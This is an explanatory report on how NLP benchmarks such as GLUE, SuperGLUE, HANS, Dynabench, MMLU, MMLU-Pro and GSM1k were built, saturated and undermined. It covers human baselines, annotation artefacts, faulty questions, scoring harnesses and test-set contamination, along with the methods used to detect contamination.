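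The people in the baseline also had far less preparation than the models. On Quora's question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, the workers got 80.4% right, compared with 89.6% for MT-DNN. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels, so the workers had to infer the labelling conventions from 20 examples, while the models had 364,000. When the researchers gave BERT only 1,000, its accuracy fell to 77.8%, below the workers'. Expertise also mattered, as linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 on the grammar task in an earlier study, compared with the workers' 66.4. Voting tends to raise the human score, because a majority of five people will usually do better than one of them alone. The "human" score therefore doesn't show how well a typical person or a careful expert would do.

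Bowman and Dahl describe another advantage that models have on questions without an agreed answer. Most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some people argue that it does. A person gives their own opinion, while a model can learn from the training examples which answer most annotators tend to give, and so match the official label more often than any individual annotator. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several inference datasets.

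According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), some of the SuperGLUE human baselines also came from small samples of 100 test examples per task, with five workers voting on each example. If all eight baselines had used samples of that size, with scores around 90%, the margin of error on the average would be about 2 points. Some used larger samples, but DeBERTa's lead of 0.5 points is still too small to establish that it did better than even these workers.

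### Clues in the wording of the hypotheses

Another problem was how models earned their scores. For the large inference datasets, online workers read each premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone to test whether they gave the label away. The classifier should have done no better than guessing, because a hypothesis such as "There are animals outdoors" can't be labelled without its premise.

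The classifier labelled 67.0% of test examples correctly on SNLI, one of these datasets, where always choosing the most frequent label gets 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, one of the nine GLUE tasks, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most frequent label.

The workers had left clues, which researchers call annotation artefacts. To contradict a premise quickly, many added a word such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailments they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and for neutral hypotheses they added a reason or purpose. The instructions may have encouraged the last two patterns, which turned up throughout the data, because their example of the two dogs included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

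Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three inference models that were given the premises as well scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Since 72.7% is far above chance, the model must have used the premises to some extent, but its overall score overstated how well it could do without the clues. Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem, because if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, "no" would become a clue that the label is something else.

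### HANS: a test on which shortcuts fail

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test around a different kind of shortcut. A model might assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the same words. This works for most such pairs in MultiNLI's training data, where 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it. It fails on this pair:

- Premise: "The doctor was paid by the actor."
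- Hypothesis: "The doctor paid the actor."

The test, called HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. In one, a model accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". In the other, it accepts any complete clause, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it gives the correct answer and five where it doesn't. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all.

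"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (2019) trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, and tested them on HANS, a dataset that checks whether models rely on simple rules, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The models were almost always right where the rules gave the correct answer. Where the rules failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although random guessing would get 50%. BERT failed every example in which the subject and object trade places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

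HANS is not easy for people either. Online workers got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no, so they probably weren't following the same rules as the models.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MultiNLI training data and retrained the models. Most now did very well on HANS, which suggests the training data had been the main obstacle, though the models may partly have memorised the templates. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled some of those types correctly and got others entirely wrong.

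The retraining also exposed a weakness in the benchmark. BERT scored 84.1% on the ordinary MultiNLI test before the extra training and 84.4% after it, even though the two versions behaved very differently on sentences like the one about the doctor and the actor. The same workers had written the test and training examples under the same instructions, so a shortcut that worked in training also worked in the test.

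The four models were weaker than the ones that later passed the human baselines, so the HANS results alone don't show how much MT-DNN or DeBERTa relied on such rules. Bowman and Dahl cite other studies in which systems at the top of the leaderboards failed badly on simple test cases.

### Better fixed tests

In April 2021, two groups published opposite proposals for what should come next. Bowman and Dahl wanted to keep fixed test sets and improve them. They set out four criteria and argued that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all of them.

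The first criterion is validity, meaning that a higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. This requires varied examples and no usable shortcuts. The second is reliable labels, with ambiguous questions removed or scored to accept more than one answer. The third is enough questions to detect the differences that matter, which becomes harder as scores rise. Telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as telling 80% from 81%. The last is that a benchmark should not reward systems for social prejudice, such as associating certain names with certain jobs.

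Bowman and Dahl acknowledged the difficulties. They estimated that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, and they had no simple test for validity. SuperGLUE already required users to run a gender bias test before they could see their other results, but most papers left the bias score out.

### Dynabench: tests that change with the models

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) proposed abandoning the single fixed test. A team led from Facebook AI Research built the Dynabench website, where people tried to write examples that a current model would get wrong, such as a hypothesis for a given premise. They saw the model's answer at once, and if it was wrong, other people checked that the example was sound. The collected examples served both to test models and to train better ones. A stronger model then became the target of the next round.

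Dynabench's approach grew out of Adversarial NLI, an inference dataset built in three rounds. People tried to fool BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models, which were stronger, in the second and third. Models that scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI scored no higher than 50% on the later two rounds. Dynabench started with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. People had fooled the models in 33% to 44% of the examples collected.

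Some evidence suggested that the rounds also improved the models. After four rounds on hate speech, the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's makers had tried. Each example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues expected costs to rise as models became harder to fool, but they hoped such tests would last longer.

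Bowman and Dahl objected that examples written to make one model fail are a poor way to compare it with others. Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 questions right and make their mistakes independently. On a new test made up of the 100 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B about 90%. The models are equally good, but the test leaves out most of B's mistakes. A developer can therefore reach the top of the leaderboard with a model that is different from the targeted one but no better. Selecting questions this way also removes whatever the targeted model already does well, so the test may no longer cover the whole task.

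Kiela and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They proposed using several models with different designs as joint targets, so that the examples would depend less on any one model's quirks. They also wanted to score new models on all earlier rounds and on good fixed tests, and noted that results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. They conceded that the criticism about models that did not exist yet was "very valid". A varied group of good models might stand in for future ones, but they could not guarantee it.

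Their reply reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, so Dynabench remains more useful for finding weaknesses than for ranking models. Bowman and Dahl suggested a fairer version, in which people write questions aimed at the weaknesses of each of several systems, and the organisers compare how hard each system is to defeat.

Dynabench moved away from its original purpose. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended it so that developers could upload whole models, which the site scored for speed, memory use and robustness as well as accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for creating new tasks. MLCommons, an association that runs benchmarks for AI hardware, set up a working group to develop the platform. By March 2023, according to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, Dynabench was hosting the leaderboards of DataPerf, a set of contests about data. In one contest,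 entrants with limited information had to choose which training datasets to "buy". MLCommons later combined DataPerf and Dynabench in a single working group on data for machine learning.

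## MMLU: from hard exam to unreported score, 2020 to 2026

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Developers turned to it after SuperGLUE. When it appeared in September 2020, the best model got fewer than half of the questions right. GPT-4 reached 86.4% two and a half years later. By August 2026, the leading developers no longer published MMLU scores for their newest models.

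### An exam collected from the internet

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to measure how much models learn from their training text. That text already included all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but existing benchmarks mostly tested language skills or things that almost every child knows. MMLU covers subjects that people have to study. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.

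Every question has four options. One high school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75. A much harder question, from the professional medicine section, describes a patient with a low calcium level after a thyroid operation and asks which damaged blood vessel is responsible.

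GLUE came with up to hundreds of thousands of training examples per task, while MMLU gives a model at most five solved questions from the same subject before the one it has to answer. Without a large training set, a model has less chance to learn accidental clues like those in the inference datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-text answers are hard to score. In their harness, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability.

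Random guessing scores 25%, and online workers without special training scored 34.5%. The expert baseline of 89.8% is an estimate, since no group of experts took the whole test. It uses the 95th-percentile score for exams with published results, which was about 87% for the medical exam, and "an educated guess" for the other subjects.

Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored no better than chance. The largest version, with 175 billion, scored 43.9% overall, and its subject scores ranged from 26% on college chemistry to 69% on US foreign policy. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

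### From 43.9% to about 90%

| Date | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| September 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% |
| June 2022 | Best published result | 67.5% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% |
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% |
| By August 2026 | Sarvam-105B, an Indian model | 90.6% |

These scores come from different prompts and harnesses, so gaps of a few points between rows mean little. The jump between 2022 and 2023 is far too large to come from differences in testing, and it surprised most people who had tried to predict it.

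Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote MMLU, commissioned forecasts in 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters expected a score of 57.1% by June 2022, ten points below the actual result, which fell outside their 90% interval. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a larger miss for June 2023, with a median forecast of 72.5% and an actual result of 86.4%. Steinhardt had called that median too low at the time, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74%.

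The small prizes, which averaged about $20 per person per question, and the platform's limit on how wide a range forecasters could enter may partly explain the error. But a separate tournament in 2022 erred in the same direction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts in the relevant field gave a 25% probability to the MMLU result that models reached, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of general forecasting, gave it 7.2%. Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus came closer, and the 2023 result was well within both of their ranges. GPT-4 set that record with the ordinary five-example prompt and no special training for the test, so Steinhardt attributes the gain mainly to scale.

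Scores then almost stopped rising. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *MMLU-Pro* that most leading models of early and mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87% on MMLU. GPT-4o improved on its predecessor by more than ten points on the mathematics benchmark MATH, but by only about one point on MMLU.

### One model, several scores

With about 14,000 test questions, MMLU has a standard error of only 0.3 points for a model that scores 86%. The choice of prompt and harness affects the score much more. When Wang and colleagues ran models with 24 reasonable prompts, each model's score typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by 11. This variation was larger than the gap of about one point between the leading models of 2024.

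In 2023, a dispute arose over the harness, the code used to run and score MMLU. Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models gave Meta's LLaMA-65B a score of 48.8%, while Meta had reported 63.4%. Hugging Face then ran the model through three implementations of the test. The original code, which compares the probabilities of the four letters, gave 63.6%. Stanford's HELM, which counts an answer as correct only if the model's most probable next word is the correct letter, gave 63.7%. The leaderboard used a third implementation, from the research group EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text. The wording of an option could therefore affect the result, even if the model gave the correct letter the highest probability.

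The choice of code also changed how models ranked. Falcon-40B was well behind LLaMA-65B with the original code, scoring 55.8%, but ahead of it with EleutherAI's, scoring 52.7%. EleutherAI later changed its implementation to follow the original.

The other well-known case involved the prompting method. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported 90.0% on MMLU, just above the expert estimate and well above GPT-4's 86.4%. GPT-4 had answered each question once, after five examples. Gemini Ultra had written out its reasoning 32 times per question. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the harness took the majority answer, and otherwise it used the answer the model gave without the reasoning. Google's technical report gave results for both models under both methods:

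| Model | Five examples, one answer | 32 reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

Gemini and GPT-4 each led by 2.7 points under one of the two methods. Both comparisons are legitimate. One method is closer to what a user gets from a single quick answer, and the other is closer to what a model can do with much more computation. Comparing Gemini's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4% mixes the methods and makes Gemini's lead look larger than it was under either. Gemini's score also passed the expert estimate of 89.8%, but this meant little because part of that estimate was a guess.

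Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help on MMLU. Wang and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4o's score from 87.2% to 88.7%, made almost no difference to GPT-4-Turbo's, and lowered that of the small model Llama-3-8B from 66.6% to 62.7%. Many of the questions test whether a model knows a fact, and writing out more steps doesn't help a model that doesn't know it.

### MMLU-Redux and the ceiling

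Faulty questions caused part of the plateau. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects. They first decided whether the question and its options were clear. They then looked for the original source or other reliable evidence, and judged whether exactly one option was correct and whether it matched the answer key. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, labels each question as sound or gives the type of fault.

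Gema and colleagues weighted the results by the size of each subject and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty:

| Fault | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong option in the key | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions, including 33 with the wrong answer marked as correct. In one question, the answer marked as correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In college chemistry, 21 questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, and some questions had been copied so badly that part of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared.

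The virology figure, the one people usually quote, has little effect on the overall score because the subject has only 166 questions. Its faults account for about 0.7 of the 6.49 points. Professional law, with 1,534 questions and faults in 18% of the sample, accounts for about 2 points. The virology figure is also less certain than some of the others. Agreement among three annotators on whether questions were faulty was 0.67 for virology and 1.0 for formal logic, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

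The ceiling is below 100%, but the exact figure depends on how the unclear questions are treated. Some questions have a wrong answer key or no correct option, so a model can't earn those points by answering correctly. This puts the ceiling at 98% or below. On the other faulty questions, a good model will sometimes choose the option marked correct and sometimes another defensible one. If it missed all of these as well, the ceiling would be 93.5%.

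Wang and colleagues suggest that such errors had put a ceiling on the scores of the leading models of 2024. The figures from MMLU-Redux support this only in part. Faulty questions can explain at most 6.5 of the 13 points lost by a model that scores 87%. Even a model that scores 90% must get at least 3.5% of the questions wrong through its own mistakes.

In professional law and formal logic, some models also chose the answer in the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the test, a form of the contamination covered in the next section. But most of the faulty questions in those two subjects had more than one correct option, so a model could sometimes have chosen the one in the key without having seen the question before.

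Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors change how models rank. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B was 16th on all questions and joint first among ten leading models on the sound ones. But only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound, and first place (93%) and fifth (91%) were one question apart. The case for correcting the test is strong, but these changes in single-subject rankings are weak evidence about which model is better.

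Models could not yet check the questions themselves. Given passages from a search index, Claude 3 Opus found 84% of the faulty questions, but it also flagged many sound ones.

### MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to be harder than MMLU and less sensitive to changes in the prompt. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models got right, about 42% of the total. They then added problems from a science and engineering website and two existing datasets of theorem and science questions.

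GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra options, meant to be wrong, to bring each question up to ten, but some were correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for these, and human experts checked what it found and removed 1,953 from the MMLU questions alone. The final test has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, with an average of 9.47 options, so guessing scores about 11%. The mix of sources varies a lot by subject, from law and history, where all the questions come from MMLU, to engineering, where 93% come from the website.

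Scores fell by 16 to 33 points when models moved to the new test:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7% | 35.4% |

Fewer lucky guesses explain some of the drop for weak models, but very little of it for strong ones. If scores are rescaled so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is 100, Llama-3-8B falls by about 23 points instead of 27, and GPT-4o still falls by almost 16.

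The larger change was that the questions required more reasoning. GPT-4o gained 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 1.5 on MMLU. Experts who examined 120 of its mistakes attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. The new test also separated models better, as GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by 8.9 points, up from 2.2 on MMLU. Changing the prompt typically moved scores by about 2 points, half as much as on MMLU.

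Selecting questions that some models fail is a mild version of the method that Bowman and Dahl had criticised in Dynabench. The filtering models were much weaker than the ones the test was meant to compare, so the filtering is less likely to have biased comparisons among the leading models. GPT-4-Turbo had written many of the wrong options but did not seem to benefit, since it lost more points than GPT-4o. Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's errors remain in MMLU-Pro despite the cleaning.

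The extra room lasted about two years. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists a score of 91.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That is 19 points above GPT-4o's result at launch, and higher than GPT-4o ever scored on the original MMLU.

### Where MMLU is still in use

In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain found no published MMLU scores for four leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. OpenAI had published one for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so the omission became general only after that. A missing score may mean that a developer didn't run the test or that it didn't publish the result, and this ambiguity affects many older benchmarks.

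MMLU also meets two of the criteria for retirement that *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper uses MMLU as an example of both saturation and a high rate of annotation errors, but does not say that developers should drop it.

The developers that still report MMLU scores are mainly those further from the frontier. India's Sarvam AI and Krutrim both do, and Sarvam-105B's 90.6% would have been a record at the start of 2024. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, the same model scores 78.7%, about 15 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. A high MMLU score still indicates broad knowledge, but it no longer shows how close a model is to the best. Some smaller models also lack a reported score. Agarwal and Jain found none for three mid-sized models from outside India, including Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron 3 Super.

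Translated MMLU questions are also used to compare how well a model works in different languages. Global MMLU, from 2024, covers 42 languages and examines which questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture. This matters because the questions' American content remains after translation. The professional law questions, for example, assume US law without specifying it, so an answer that is correct under another country's law can be marked wrong.

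## Test questions in the training data, 2020 to 2026

The students who assembled MMLU copied its questions from free websites. Developers of language models collect training text from the same websites, so a model may have trained on a test question and its answer before anyone tests the model. The ImageNet challenge supplied its own training images, but a modern language model learns from trillions of words that nobody has read in full and most developers don't publish.

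### How test questions reach training data

Much contamination is probably accidental. Web crawlers copy test files from public code sites. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions can carry a question into the training data without the original file. New benchmarks are also hard to exclude because people copy them to other sites and discussion forums soon after release, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026).

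Other leaks come from data that developers choose or make themselves. Public question-and-answer datasets for fine-tuning sometimes include benchmark questions, and developers may generate synthetic training data from benchmark problems. Some developers deliberately add test questions to raise their scores.

Private tests can leak too. To test a commercial model, researchers usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that the developer may store the questions and later train on them. If a model has learned the answers, another model trained on its outputs can learn them too.

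Developers can also train on similar tasks without using the test itself. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on parts of the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Those sets are meant for training, so this broke no rule, but it gave GPT-4 preparation that some competing models may not have had.

The effect of leaked test questions depends on how many copies are in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, and scores rose with the number of copies and with model size. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), four copies of each benchmark question had less effect as training continued. A single copy in a very large training run may therefore hardly change a score.

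### Searching the training text

Researchers usually find copies by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers tried to remove text that overlapped with their benchmarks, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they rescored the model on a "clean" version of each benchmark, leaving out every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. The search flagged more than half of the questions on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed.

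Many of the matches were harmless. On three reading tests, the search flagged over 90% of the questions because the training text contained the passages, but in every case the researchers inspected, the questions and answers were absent. In a set of Winograd pronoun puzzles, however, 132 were in the training text, and the score on the clean ones was 2.6% lower. An n-gram search can't show whether such overlap raised a score. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the clean score was 3 points lower, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the clean questions may simply have been harder.

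N-gram matching is still standard. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models, searched the models' training data for 8-gram matches with 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. The paper notes that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

Only someone with the training data can search it for test questions, so outsiders usually have to trust the developer. OpenAI reported no contamination in the Codeforces programming problems it used to test GPT-4, but others later disputed this.

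A canary string makes the search easier. Benchmark makers put this unique sequence of characters in every file so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. *reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. Users later got Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to recite the BIG-bench string, so some documents containing it had reached the training data. Those documents may have been discussions of the benchmark rather than the tasks. A model that can't recite the string may still have trained on the tasks, because searching for the string misses questions copied without it.

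### Testing for a memorised order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for contamination that doesn't require the training data. If the questions in a file are in random order, a model that has memorised the file should assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders, while a model that has never trained on the file should not.

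The researchers divide the file into blocks, for example 50 blocks of 20 questions. For each block they calculate

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the text. If s is reliably above zero across the blocks, they conclude that the model trained on the file. With a significance threshold of 5%, the test will wrongly flag about 5% of uncontaminated files. This guarantee fails if the questions follow a pattern, such as numbering or grouping by topic. Oren and colleagues suspected this of at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files.

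To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text containing ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets inserted at least 10 times and none of the three inserted once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest signal, for Mistral 7B on the science test ARC-Easy, was borderline given how many pairs of model and benchmark they had tested. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to several models of similar size, using multilingual benchmarks, and found signs of contamination in all but one.

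A positive result is strong evidence if the file is in random order. A negative result mostly rules out repeated copies of the whole file. The test can't detect paraphrases or single questions quoted on a forum, and it needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide.

Other methods look for unusually high probabilities on individual questions. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), these signals can be weak in modern models because the values for seen and unseen text overlap. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2026), Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues instead measure how a model's confidence changes when it first gets other examples from the same dataset. The examples usually raise its confidence on an unfamiliar dataset, but may lower it on one it was trained on.

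### GSM1k: a new copy of a school mathematics test

Another approach is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores fall, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, which OpenAI had released in 2021. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. Leading models scored over 95% on GSM8K by June 2024.

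The company Scale AI paid annotators about $180,000 for the new test, GSM1k, or roughly $150 per problem. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person solved them independently, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

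They compared the difficulty of the two tests in several ways:

- People who had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test may be slightly easier.
- Two models whose training data dates from before GSM8K's release scored about the same on both.

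The table gives the range of drops from GSM8K to GSM1k within each model family, calculated from the published results. A negative number means a model did better on the new test.

| Family | Models tested | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Gemma | 4 | −0.1 to 4.3 |
| Mistral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
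| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points. An early version of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reported drops of up to 13%. Later versions replaced that figure, but Scale AI's web page on the study repeats it.

For a model that scores about 80%, a drop of less than 3 points could be chance. The pattern across a family of models is more informative. Nine of the ten Mistral models dropped, although few of the drops were convincing alone. With a different prompt, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model that other researchers had trained further on mathematics, dropped by about 7 points with either prompt.

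Memorised test questions explain part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, with clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd showed a large drop even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their public training data included a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by collecting similar training data, or by saving many versions of the model and releasing the one that scores best.

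Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems. The most capable models' scores dropped little, either because their developers had filtered the data better or because the models could solve such problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company was unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

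GSM1k can't detect every kind of preparation. Its problems are so similar to GSM8K's that people can't tell them apart, so a model that has practised on thousands of such problems will do well on both.

### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data or choosing training text that raises benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models that received different amounts of it.

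They tested 56 base models, which had not gone through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices in their reports. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, and r is the score from guessing. Models score no better than guessing until log C reaches c, and α is the rate at which they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. The important term is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

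With the same amount of training computation, newer models scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap nearly disappeared.

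| Benchmark | Gap before preparation | Gap after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 |

The last two rows help to separate the effect of practice from that of memorised answers. In the usual form of ARC and HellaSwag, the model doesn't see a list of options. The harness compares the probabilities of the possible answers as continuations of the question, and newer models had no significant lead on this version. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by more than 11 points on the same questions. Their lead on MMLU almost vanished when the harness no longer listed the options. Newer models were therefore mainly better at choosing a letter, since some of their lead should have remained if they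 had memorised MMLU's answers.

The adjustment also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the older Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU. After it, all three families improved with more computation at about the same rate.

Whether the original scores were misleading depends on how people use them. The unadjusted score is better for finding out which model answers exam questions best, since practice helps with that, while the adjusted score is better for judging whether developers have found a more efficient way to train models in general. Solving word problems is closer to a useful skill than choosing a lettered answer, so the 19 points on GSM8K are harder to dismiss than the 7 on MMLU. The adjustment is impractical for many commercial models, because outsiders can't fine-tune them all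 on the same data.

### Test questions in different words

A training example can pose the same problem as a test question in different words, which places it between a copied question and general practice. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such "semantic duplicates" in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. They searched 1% of the general training text and all of the data for later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program found the texts most similar in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether solving one would be enough to solve the other.

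Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate in the training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of harder Codeforces problems. They tried several developers' published filtering methods, and the best removed only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic test. Olmo's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since removed the copies from the data.

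These percentages should be read with some caution. One MBPP problem asks for a program to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise that many people would have written without knowing about MBPP. For the Codeforces figure, a language model judged at least 100 candidates per problem, so even a few false positives could raise it. A stronger model did recheck the positive cases.

The second part of the study measured how much duplicates raise scores. The researchers divided the 250 questions in MuSR, a reasoning test with no duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, in half. They wrote four duplicates of each question in one half and mixed these 500 into 9,500 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through this data, three models scored between 10 and 11 points higher on the *other* half of MuSR than they did after training on ordinary examples alone. In a separate experiment, training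 on texts about similar topics made almost no difference.

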